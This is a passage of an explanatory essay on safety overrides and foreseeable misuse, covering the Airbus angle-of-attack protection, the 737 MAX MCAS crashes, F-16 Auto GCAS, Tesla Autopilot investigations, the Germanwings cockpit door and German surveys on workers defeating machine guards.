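- During a manoeuvre that increases the load factor, with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted, the black and amber strip moves rapidly by more than 30 knots.

If one ADR was already out of order before the flight, the crew turns off only one more.

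The procedure spares pilots from having to work out which sensor is wrong, the problem that delayed the Lufthansa crew. With only one ADR left, the aircraft drops to alternate law whether or not that unit is right. In the second and third situations, a crew can also inhibit the protection before it lowers the nose.

The switch-off also removes the crew's protection against a real stall. The FAA warned that another low-speed marking might then be displayed incorrectly, and suggested using the flight path vector, a symbol that shows where the aircraft is actually heading. Adding the procedure to the flight manual took an hour's work, or $85, for each of the 953 aircraft on the US register.

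A dedicated "protection off" button would be quicker to use in a dive than two ADR switches that the crew first has to find. But a crew who misread a genuine activation, as the Trident's crew did at Staines, could also switch the protection off faster. A reasonable compromise is for crews to switch it off only when they see signs that a real stall would not normally produce, provided they remember those signs under stress.

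Regulators also addressed the angle-of-attack sensors. In May 2015 EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) required airlines to replace sensor types that appeared more vulnerable to bad weather. Airlines had seven months to do this on the A318 and A321, and 22 months on the A319 and A320. An earlier directive, *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012), followed a climb in which all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 became blocked and the same protection activated. Investigators suspected the cone-shaped plates on which the sensors were mounted, and EASA later ordered airlines to replace those plates with flat ones on the A320 family. This removed one suspected cause of blockage, but the protection still depended on sensors that could freeze at the same time.

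Frozen sensors can also stop a protection from acting when it should. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that in November 2008, water that had entered an A320's sensors during a rinse froze in flight near Perpignan, and two of the three vanes stopped moving. The crew did not notice, and later slowed the aircraft on purpose to check its low-speed protections. The protections could not respond because the vanes did not register the change in angle of attack. The crew lost control and all seven people on board died. A pilot who trusts a hard limit enough to fly up to it depends completely on the sensors.

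### MCAS and an override that was hard to use

The Boeing 737 MAX had a protection that pilots could override in principle. At high angles of attack, its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they help lift the nose at high angles of attack. This makes the pilot's pull on the controls lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing needed MCAS because certification rules require the pull to get heavier.

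An early version of MCAS acted only if both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended the system to lower speeds, where the load factor would not be high. The final version relied on angle of attack alone, measured by one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a fault in that sensor was enough to set it off. It could also move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as the early version.

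Each MCAS activation lasted up to about ten seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. This could repeat without limit, and unless the pilots fully reversed each movement, the stabiliser went further nose-down every time.

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop unwanted nose-down trim by pulling back on the column, which operated a cutout. Boeing disabled this cutout for MCAS because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The change took away the override that a pilot would make by instinct. Flight manuals did not explain MCAS, so pilots could not have learned about the change from them.

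The crew's remaining option was a pair of cutout switches on the central pedestal. On the previous generation of 737s, one switch cut off the automatic trim and left the pilots' own trim switches working, but on the MAX either switch cut off both. The crew then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel beside the pedestal by hand. As with the Trident's original lever, a crew had to give up a useful function to stop the harmful one.

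On 28 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The crew eventually used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. Their maintenance report did not mention the switches or the stick shaker, which had operated throughout the flight. The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as Flight 610 with the same fault. The captain reversed MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter inputs. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

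Boeing and the FAA then told airlines that crews should use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, one sensor failed just after take-off, and MCAS moved the stabiliser twice. About 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for the cutout switches. A third command from MCAS then had no effect.

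But the stabiliser was still well nose-down, and the engines were still at take-off power. The load on the tail increased as the aircraft accelerated, and the captain's pull on the column added to it. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel and told the captain that it was not working. About two and a half minutes after the crew had cut off the electric trim, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots, so they had apparently turned it back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

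In 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing's safety assessment for assuming that pilots would recognise unwanted trim and correct it promptly. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement, but not the stick shaker or the speed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor would also cause. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to control the speed. A crew who reduced thrust early and trimmed fully before using the switches would probably have recovered. But this override worked only if the pilots took several actions in a particular order, within about a minute, while a stall warning shook the column.

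### What Boeing changed

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software, the warnings and the crew procedures.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| **MCAS compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees** | Fewer spurious activations |
| **The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands** | Fewer wrong trim movements from computer faults |
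| **MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high** | Easier to override, because the movements no longer add up |
| **MCAS can never move the stabiliser so far that the column cannot counter it** | Easier to override, because pulling is enough to keep control |
| **A warning that the sensors disagree works on every aircraft** | Easier to recognise a false reading |
| **Revised checklists and compulsory simulator training** | Easier to override, because pilots know and have practised the steps |

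Comparing the sensors would have prevented both accidents. This has little downside, because the aircraft remains safe to fly without MCAS. But it would not help if both sensors froze at the same angle, as they did on the Lufthansa flight. In that case, the limit on stabiliser movement would still let pilots keep control by pulling on the column, even if MCAS activated falsely. The limit is therefore the more important change, though the comparison will prevent more incidents.

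Boeing did not make the trim wheel easier to turn at high speed. According to the revised checklist, slowing down reduces the effort needed, and both pilots can turn the wheel together. The cutout switches still disable the pilots' electric trim along with the automatic trim. Crews should now need the wheel less often, because MCAS can no longer push the stabiliser as far.

EASA went further by allowing crews to stop a false stick shaker warning by pulling its circuit breaker, as BEA had done on the Trident in 1966. It also got Boeing to agree to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data.

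### When a person has no time to decide

All these cases favour a usable override for the pilot, but some dangers develop too fast for a person to respond. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compared warnings with automatic action in two driving situations and concluded that a machine should sometimes take control without permission, even in a system built around human authority.

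In one, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. A warning prevents the collision only if the computer recognises the danger, correctly detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver then brakes in time. Assuming the computer's two judgements fail independently, the probabilities are:

- **Warning:** P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)
- **Automatic braking:** P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised)

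Suppose the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 98% of cases where the driver fails to act, and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 93% of the collisions and warnings prevent 65%. Automatic braking can never do worse than warnings on this measure, because warnings also depend on the driver responding in time.

That result is nearly true by definition. It is harder to judge how much harm false activations do. Both designs produce them equally often, but an unnecessary warning only annoys the driver, whereas unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. With the figures above, automatic braking prevents 0.3 more collisions than a warning for each genuine activation. If there are 100 false activations for every genuine one, automatic braking is better than a warning only if the average false braking does less than 0.3% of the harm of a collision.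 Inagaki and Sheridan's conclusion therefore holds only for systems that rarely activate falsely or whose false activations do little harm.

In the other situation, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (a soft limit) or ignore the driver's steering for a moment (a hard limit). If the computer is right, the hard limit always prevents the collision, while the soft limit works only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre. If the computer is wrong, the driver can still change lanes under the soft limit by steering harder, but not under the hard limit.

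In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a hard block on changing lanes. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so bad experiences with it cannot explain the difference. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. They propose that the machine take control automatically and that the person be able to take it back.

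Automatic braking can also wait longer than a warning because it does not have to leave the driver time to respond, and this delay reduces false activations.

### Acting at the last moment

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a nearly extreme example of this idea. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16 and helped develop the system, reports in *Auto GCAS* that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths result from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when pilots faint under high g, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target.

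Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a digital terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict whether a recovery would still clear the ground. At the last moment when a recovery is still possible, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up earlier, so the lack of a response by then is good evidence that the pilot cannot act.

The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions, which was the system's purpose. This order made sense because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their work, and they would soon switch off a system that pulled them out of attack runs they had under control. The order also meant that engineers could not improve protection by making the system act earlier if that would interfere with normal flying.

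The pilot can override a recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick, or assist it. Lockheed Martin describes a case in which a student fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and the aircraft started to recover by itself. The student then woke up and pulled harder. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, the recovery started at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Less than 30 seconds passed between loss of control and recovery.

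Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That is about one aircraft a year since the US Air Force introduced it in 2014. DefenceTalk gives 34 such accidents and 24 deaths in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, or two to three accidents a year. The fleets and the flying were different, so the figures do not measure how many accidents the system prevents. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, says that it can prevent 98% of deaths from such accidents.

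There is less evidence on unwanted recoveries. Air Combat Command, which manages much of the US fighter fleet, reports that the test programme recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Even if each test was independent and representative, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. The tests also measured whether the recoveries worked, and provide little evidence of how often the system interrupts a pilot who does not need help. The totals from Lockheed Martin and AFRL include saves but not nuisance activations.

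Studies of pilots' trust suggest that nuisance activations have not been a serious problem. Ho and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service. Most trusted it, though they remained somewhat sceptical, and reports of saved pilots strengthened that trust. Markers on the pilot's display move towards each other as an automatic recovery gets closer, and the researchers found that pilots might start using them to judge how low they can fly. Pilots would then be using a last resort as a routine aid, and would depend more on the terrain data being right.

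The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. An airliner could not use the same manoeuvre, because 5 g is twice the load its structure has to withstand in normal service. An airliner's system would have to start a gentler recovery earlier, when the pilot might still be about to act, so more of its activations would be unnecessary.

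Avoiding mid-air collisions presents a different difficulty, because the other aircraft may turn at any time. AFRL successfully tested a combined system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions in 2017. Each aircraft must send the others its position, speed and altitude for the system to act at the last moment. When AFRL described the project several years later, the Air Force still had no suitable data link for operational use.

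## What counts as foreseeable misuse

The engineers behind the F-16's ground-avoidance system expected pilots to switch it off if it kept interrupting their work, so they designed it to act as late as possible. Safety standards and some laws require designers to plan for such predictable but unwanted behaviour, which they call "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), the international standard for machine designers, defines foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the designer" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) in the online dictionary Electropedia gives almost the same definition for products and services in general. Intended use is use that follows the instructions.

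A manufacturer cannot eliminate foreseeable misuse by writing stricter instructions. If a car's manual tells drivers to watch the road at all times, looking at a phone becomes misuse, but it is still just as predictable.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and sabotage

Misuse is foreseeable if the designer could have predicted the behaviour, whether or not the person acted on purpose or deserves blame. It can therefore fall under several of the usual categories of human failure. ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Prevention* describes human error as a failure to reach a goal in the way the person planned. In a deliberate violation, the person knows the rule and breaks it, usually to save time or effort, while a saboteur wants to cause harm.

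| | Example in a car that steers itself | Should the designer plan for it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | The driver nudges the wheel, which turns the steering assistance off, and does not notice | Yes, if people are likely to make the mistake |
| **Deliberate violation** | The driver reads messages while the car steers | Yes, if the temptation is obvious |
| **Sabotage** | Someone tampers with another person's car so that it crashes | Sometimes, though security engineers usually deal with it |

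Unforeseeable use has no precedent and no obvious motive. It becomes rarer over time, because each accident makes similar behaviour easier to predict. For example, the incidents at Orly and Naples made the droop lever mistake at Staines easier to foresee.

ISO 12100 lists kinds of behaviour that designers should expect. Four of them can be turned into questions to ask about any control:

- What will people do by reflex when something goes wrong? The captain near Buffalo pulled back on the column when it shook.
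- What will they do when they are not concentrating? Many British train drivers have cancelled a warning automatically.
- What is the easiest way to get the job done? At Wootton Bassett, turning a valve was easier than stopping the train and calling the signaller.
- What will they do if they are under pressure to keep working? Factory workers who defeat machine guards are often trying to keep up production.

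These questions leave open how predictable a behaviour must be before a designer has to act on it. It is fairer to judge predictability by what the designer could have learned beforehand from accident reports, complaints, trials and similar products, because almost anything looks predictable after an accident.

### Design, guard, warn

ISO 12100 also ranks the remedies. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, or reduce the risk, by changing the machine itself. If a powered lid could crush fingers, they might fit a motor too weak to injure anyone. They should use safeguards, such as a fixed cover or a sensor that stops the lid, only for hazards they cannot reasonably remove and risks they cannot reduce enough by design. Warnings and instructions come last and deal with the risk that remains.

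Reducing the hazard through design first, then adding guards, then warnings, is especially important for misuse. A motor too weak to injure anyone protects people whatever they do, while a cover protects them only until somebody takes it off. A warning works only if people follow it, and misuse by definition means they have not followed the instructions.

EU law requires machinery makers to consider foreseeable misuse. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, explains that this duty already exists under the Machinery Directive of 2006. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace that directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed the date from 14 January. The European Commission must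 also consider foreseeable misuse when deciding which types of machine need stricter checks before sale. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "foreseeable misuse".

The Machinery Regulation largely excludes cars and aircraft, which have their own rules. For driver assistance, the main standard on misuse is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the system cannot handle a situation or because the driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

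ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". Its scope therefore includes a driver whose attention drifts, but may not include one who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor. The broader definition in ISO 12100 suits the second case better, because a misuse is clearly predictable if people can buy a product designed for it. In 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered a company to stop selling such a weight.

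### Drivers who stop watching

A car with Level 2 automation steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over at once if it makes a mistake. Drivers are tempted to misuse these systems because they work well most of the time. After hundreds of uneventful kilometres, looking away for a few seconds seems safe.

Tesla's version, Autopilot, combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with a steering function called Autosteer. For years, its main check that drivers were engaged was to measure torque, the small turning force their hands apply to the wheel.

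On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, steered into the area between the main road and an exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver died. He had probably been playing a game on his phone, and Autopilot detected no steering force from him in the six seconds before the crash. The barrier's crash cushion was already damaged and could not absorb the impact properly.

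The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver, who was distracted and relied on it too much. The NTSB also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring contributed by making it easier for the driver to become complacent. Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, criticising a "lack of system safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuses of technology".

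Tesla had known about this kind of misuse since at least 2017. That year the NTSB reported on an earlier fatal crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck, and asked carmakers to do more to keep drivers attentive. Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had not responded two years later, while the other carmakers had given responses the NTSB considered acceptable. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so Tesla was free to ignore the request.

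### What the regulator found

NHTSA can do more, because it can press a manufacturer to recall cars with a safety defect. It opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, 13 of them fatal. For 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact.

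| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **10 seconds or more** | 19 | 17% |
| **5 to 10 seconds** | 40 | 37% |
| **2 to 5 seconds** | 42 | 39% |
| **Less than 2 seconds** | 8 | 7% |

In 135 crashes with suitable data, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet drivers who crashed had been meeting Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. This is strong evidence that the monitoring did not measure whether drivers were engaged.

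The investigation shows how these particular crashes happened and that many were avoidable, but the figures don't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less common. Distracted drivers in ordinary cars also hit things they could have seen, and nobody knows exactly how many crashes happen on Autopilot. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of police-recorded crashes.

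NHTSA also found 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have overridden the steering by accident. A push on the wheel turned off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 crashes analyzed more closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

Autopilot also resisted deliberate steering before switching Autosteer off. Like the IIHS, NHTSA thought this kind of design could discourage drivers from steering. Changing the force needed to override Autosteer could not have solved both problems, because a higher threshold would prevent some accidental overrides but make deliberate ones harder. The other systems NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. With that design, an accidental push has much less effect, and drivers who steer deliberately don't have to turn the system back on.

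### The recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all of the roughly two million cars it had made with Autopilot for the US market. Tesla wrote in its defect report, which NHTSA quoted in a letter to the company, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it concluded that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

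Tesla's remedy was a software update in five parts. One part let drivers choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering would also turn off the cruise control, so the car would slow down and the driver would be more likely to notice the override. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), Tesla had updated 98.6% of the cars by July 2025.

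That percentage measures how many cars received the software, not how many drivers became more attentive. When NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked, citing crashes of updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. An optional safeguard is little better than a warning, because the drivers who most need it are probably the least likely to choose it.

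The recall also made little use of the first step in ISO's order, which is to remove the hazard by design. A designer can block Level 2 automation on roads it is not good enough for, such as those with cross traffic. Drivers can still stop paying attention while using it, but not where it is most likely to fail. NHTSA described Tesla as unusual in the industry for combining "a weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a discussion of the Mountain View findings, calls for minimum legal requirements for how these systems interact with drivers.

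### "The driver is responsible"

Tesla replies that drivers are responsible for supervising the car. A Florida jury considered this argument in August 2025, in a case about a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo.

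Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla must pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, and several other groups that filed arguments in July list the appeal as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's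 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Tesla is right that McGee behaved recklessly, but that does not settle whether the design was adequate. Foreseeable misuse always involves somebody using a product wrongly. If that person's fault were a complete defence, designers would never have a duty to prevent misuse.

The Chamber of Commerce argues more convincingly that courts should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Under ISO 12100, whether a designer has done enough depends partly on the current state of the art. But since 2017 General Motors had been selling a system that tracked drivers' eyes, and the NTSB had asked for better monitoring that same year. It is harder to know whether a better design would have prevented this crash. People also reach for dropped phones in cars without automation, and McGee was overriding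 part of the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

### Watching the hands or the eyes

A torque sensor and an eye-tracking camera make different mistakes when they are used to judge attention.

| What the driver is doing | Torque sensor | Eye-tracking camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Watching the road with hands resting lightly on the wheel** | May warn needlessly | Does not warn |
| **Looking at a phone with one hand on the wheel** | Does not warn | Warns |
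| **Looking at a phone with a weight on the wheel** | Does not warn | Warns |
| **Looking at the road but thinking about something else** | Does not warn | Usually does not warn |
| **Watching the road in dark sunglasses or poor light** | Works normally | May lose track of the eyes |

Eye tracking measures a driver's attention better than torque sensors do, because drivers supervise the car mainly by looking. Torque sensors are also more likely to teach bad habits, since an attentive driver who gets a needless warning soon learns to silence it with a small tug on the wheel. A driver who is not paying attention can do the same without looking up.

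A camera could warn drivers who have looked away for three seconds. In 59 of the 109 crashes NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. Even a driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared would have had at least two seconds after the warning, enough to start braking. Many drivers had probably looked away earlier and would have had longer.

Drivers can cover a camera, but designers can make the assistance unavailable when the camera cannot see a face. An attentive driver would then sometimes have to drive without assistance. Since July 2026 the EU has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the cars have Level 2 automation.

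### The door that kept the captain out

Tesla could have improved its monitoring without making the cars much worse in other ways. The reinforced cockpit door is a harder case because the feature that protects pilots from one kind of misuse makes another possible.

France's accident investigation bureau is known as the BEA, like the airline that flew the Trident, but the two are unrelated. The BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) describes the lock on a Germanwings Airbus A320. Its logic is easiest to follow as a series of problems and solutions:

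1. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could resist bullets and forced entry, and that pilots could lock from their seats. This kept hijackers out, but it would also keep the cabin crew out if the pilots collapsed.
2. The lock therefore had an emergency code. When someone entered it on a keypad outside, a buzzer sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds.
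3. A hijacker might force a member of the crew to reveal the code. A pilot could therefore refuse entry by moving a switch to "LOCK", which disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could repeat this as often as necessary.
4. The switch worked in the same way whoever was in the cockpit and whoever was outside. A pilot alone in the cockpit could use it to keep out the other pilot.

The "LOCK" position overrides the emergency code. It has to be easy to use because a pilot under attack has 15 seconds to respond. It works the same way whether the person refusing entry is protecting the aircraft or threatening it.

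On 24 March 2015, Germanwings Flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The co-pilot had hidden a serious mental illness from the airline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| **09:30:24** | The captain leaves the cockpit. |
| **09:30:53** | The co-pilot changes the autopilot's selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. |
| **09:34:31** | Someone outside uses the keypad to request entry. |
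| **09:35:04** | The first of four calls from the cabin sounds in the cockpit. |
| **09:35:32** | Someone knocks on the door. |
| **09:39:30** | The first of five violent blows hits the door. |
| **09:41:06** | The aircraft hits a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. |

The investigators concluded that the co-pilot kept the door locked on purpose, but they could not identify the sound of the switch on the cockpit recording. The only buzz during the descent lasted one second, so it probably came from the normal code. The emergency code would have produced a longer buzz unless the co-pilot had cut it off. There may have been no further buzzes because he had disabled the keypad, or because the crew never tried the emergency code.

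### Could the designers have foreseen it?

There were precedents for the Germanwings crash, although a pilot who crashes on purpose is closer to a saboteur than to an inattentive driver. The French BEA lists several crashes before 2001 in which a pilot acted deliberately or may have done so. In November 2013, 16 months before the Germanwings crash, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight was alone in the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to the ground. The recording includes repeated knocking and attempts to enter the cockpit. All 33 people on board died.

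The investigators found that regulators had never fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. The regulators had seen terrorism as the greater danger, and had planned for unconscious pilots but not for a hostile one.

After the crash, the French investigators considered three ways of redesigning the door:

- A fingerprint reader could let pilots in during an emergency. But hijackers could force a pilot to use it, which is the problem that the "LOCK" switch was meant to solve.
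- A pilot who left the cockpit could take a key. Hijackers could then take it from the pilot.
- Aircraft makers could put the door behind the front lavatory, so that pilots could use it without entering the cabin. Passengers would lose a lavatory.

The investigators recommended none of these, because each either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit. They still thought hijacking was the greater threat. Their 11 recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' mental health, including when doctors should break confidentiality and how to reduce the financial cost to pilots of admitting they are unfit to fly.

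The decision to leave the lock unchanged was reasonable. The door kept a pilot out of the cockpit before two crashes that killed 183 people, but nobody can count the hijackings it has prevented. Even if those pilots had got back in, they might not have prevented the crashes. In 1999, before cockpit doors were reinforced, the captain of an EgyptAir Boeing 767 returned to the cockpit during a dive and tried to pull the nose up while the co-pilot pushed it down. The aircraft crashed, killing 217 people.

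The case against moving the door is weaker, at least for new aircraft. Moving it follows ISO's order by removing the most common reason for a pilot to leave the cockpit, and it does not give hijackers another way in. The investigators objected mainly to the cost.

### Two people in the cockpit

Regulators left the lock as it was and changed cockpit procedure instead. Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually go in. The attendant could open the door from inside, and the French investigators thought that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow train of thought.

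Requiring two people in the cockpit could not prevent every deliberate crash by a pilot. In 1982 and 1994, pilots deliberately crashed airliners with another pilot beside them. The procedure also lets another person into the cockpit, which is a security risk.

EASA (2016) surveyed the industry about the recommendation and softened it in July 2016. Airlines that had assessed the risks could then decide for themselves whether to keep the procedure.

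Ten years later, EASA reversed its position. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on 18 May, again recommends having two people in the cockpit at all times. The procedure is still not mandatory, and national authorities can accept an alternative if an airline shows that it is equally safe. EASA says experience in countries that require the procedure, including the United States, China and Japan, indicates that its risks do not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. It gives no figures, and the events are so rare that figures might not be conclusive.

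The main reason for the procedure has also changed since 2015, when regulators were responding to a deliberate act. EASA now puts more emphasis on pilots who fall ill. BAAI's *Single Pilot Operations?* describes how the co-pilot of a Lufthansa A321 with 205 people on board had a seizure while alone in the cockpit on 17 February 2024. The Express Tribune's *Lufthansa flight left pilotless for 10 minutes* reports that the captain failed several times to get back in before using the emergency code. The autopilot kept the aircraft under control in the meantime.

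The emergency code was designed for a pilot who cannot respond, and it does not help when the pilot refuses to open the door. A second person in the cockpit can help in both situations. EASA's new guidance makes that person responsible for operating the door until the absent pilot returns, so the returning pilot no longer depends on the one at the controls to get back in.

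## Why people defeat safeguards

The cockpit door's designers gave crews an emergency code for getting past the lock. Many factory machines have no similar way for workers to get past a guard when they need to, so workers improvise one.

A typical guard is a door with an interlock, a device that stops the machine from running while the door is open. On one common type, a metal tongue on the door enters a switch on the frame when the door closes. A worker who leaves a spare tongue in the switch can run the machine with the door open. This solves the worker's immediate problem, but it also removes the protection from every later task and from everyone else who uses the machine, and the manufacturer may never find out.

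### What German inspectors found

Germany's accident insurers knew of serious injuries on machines with defeated guards, but their statistics did not record how often this happened. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes two surveys that the insurers carried out, mainly in metalworking.

In one survey, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated what share of protective devices workers had defeated. The average answer was 37%, which Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, break down into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily. Nobody counted the devices, although later publications often present the 37% as a measured share. Safety specialists employed by the companies, who probably knew their own machines best, put the figure at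 just under a third.

The second survey covered 202 machines with a defeated guard. Inspectors filled in a questionnaire when they noticed one on a routine visit or when staff told them about it, and where possible they asked the operator why. This sample can't show how common defeat is, and it probably overrepresents obvious cases, but it is much better evidence of how and why people defeat guards.

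| Finding from the second survey | Share |
|---|---|
| **Defeating the guard took little effort, such as no specially made tool** | About 75% |
| **Someone could quickly restore the guard** | 90% |
| **After a special task, the guard stayed defeated during automatic running** | 69% |
| **The company tolerated it** | Almost 60% |
| **The operator felt unsafe** | 7% |

Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average. Operators most often said that doing so let them work faster or see the process better. Some said it helped them clear faults or set up the machine, and about 9% said they could not do the work otherwise. Where people had defeated a guard for set-up or automatic running, 30% to 40% of the machines had no safe way to do the job with the guard working.

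More than half of these machines dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown people how to defeat the guard.

Inspectors rated the danger from defeated guards at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.5. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since each day without an accident makes a defeated guard seem less dangerous. That is plausible, but they had no injury rates to check their assumption that the inspectors were approximately right.

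### Has it become less common?

A newer survey gives a lower figure, but this isn't good evidence of improvement. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from DGUV, the German accident insurers' umbrella organisation, reports the answers of 839 people surveyed between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 27% of machines had defeated safeguards, 17% temporarily and 10% permanently. The earlier survey was about protective devices rather than machines, and it covered far fewer industries. DGUV also recruited people partly through trade fairs and social media. In wood and metalworking, the closest match to the earlier survey, the estimate was 40%.

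The newer survey supports the earlier findings about motives. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63%), set-up (52%) and repair (51%) as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards. About 45% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors, but 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV says this is because light barriers get in the way less.

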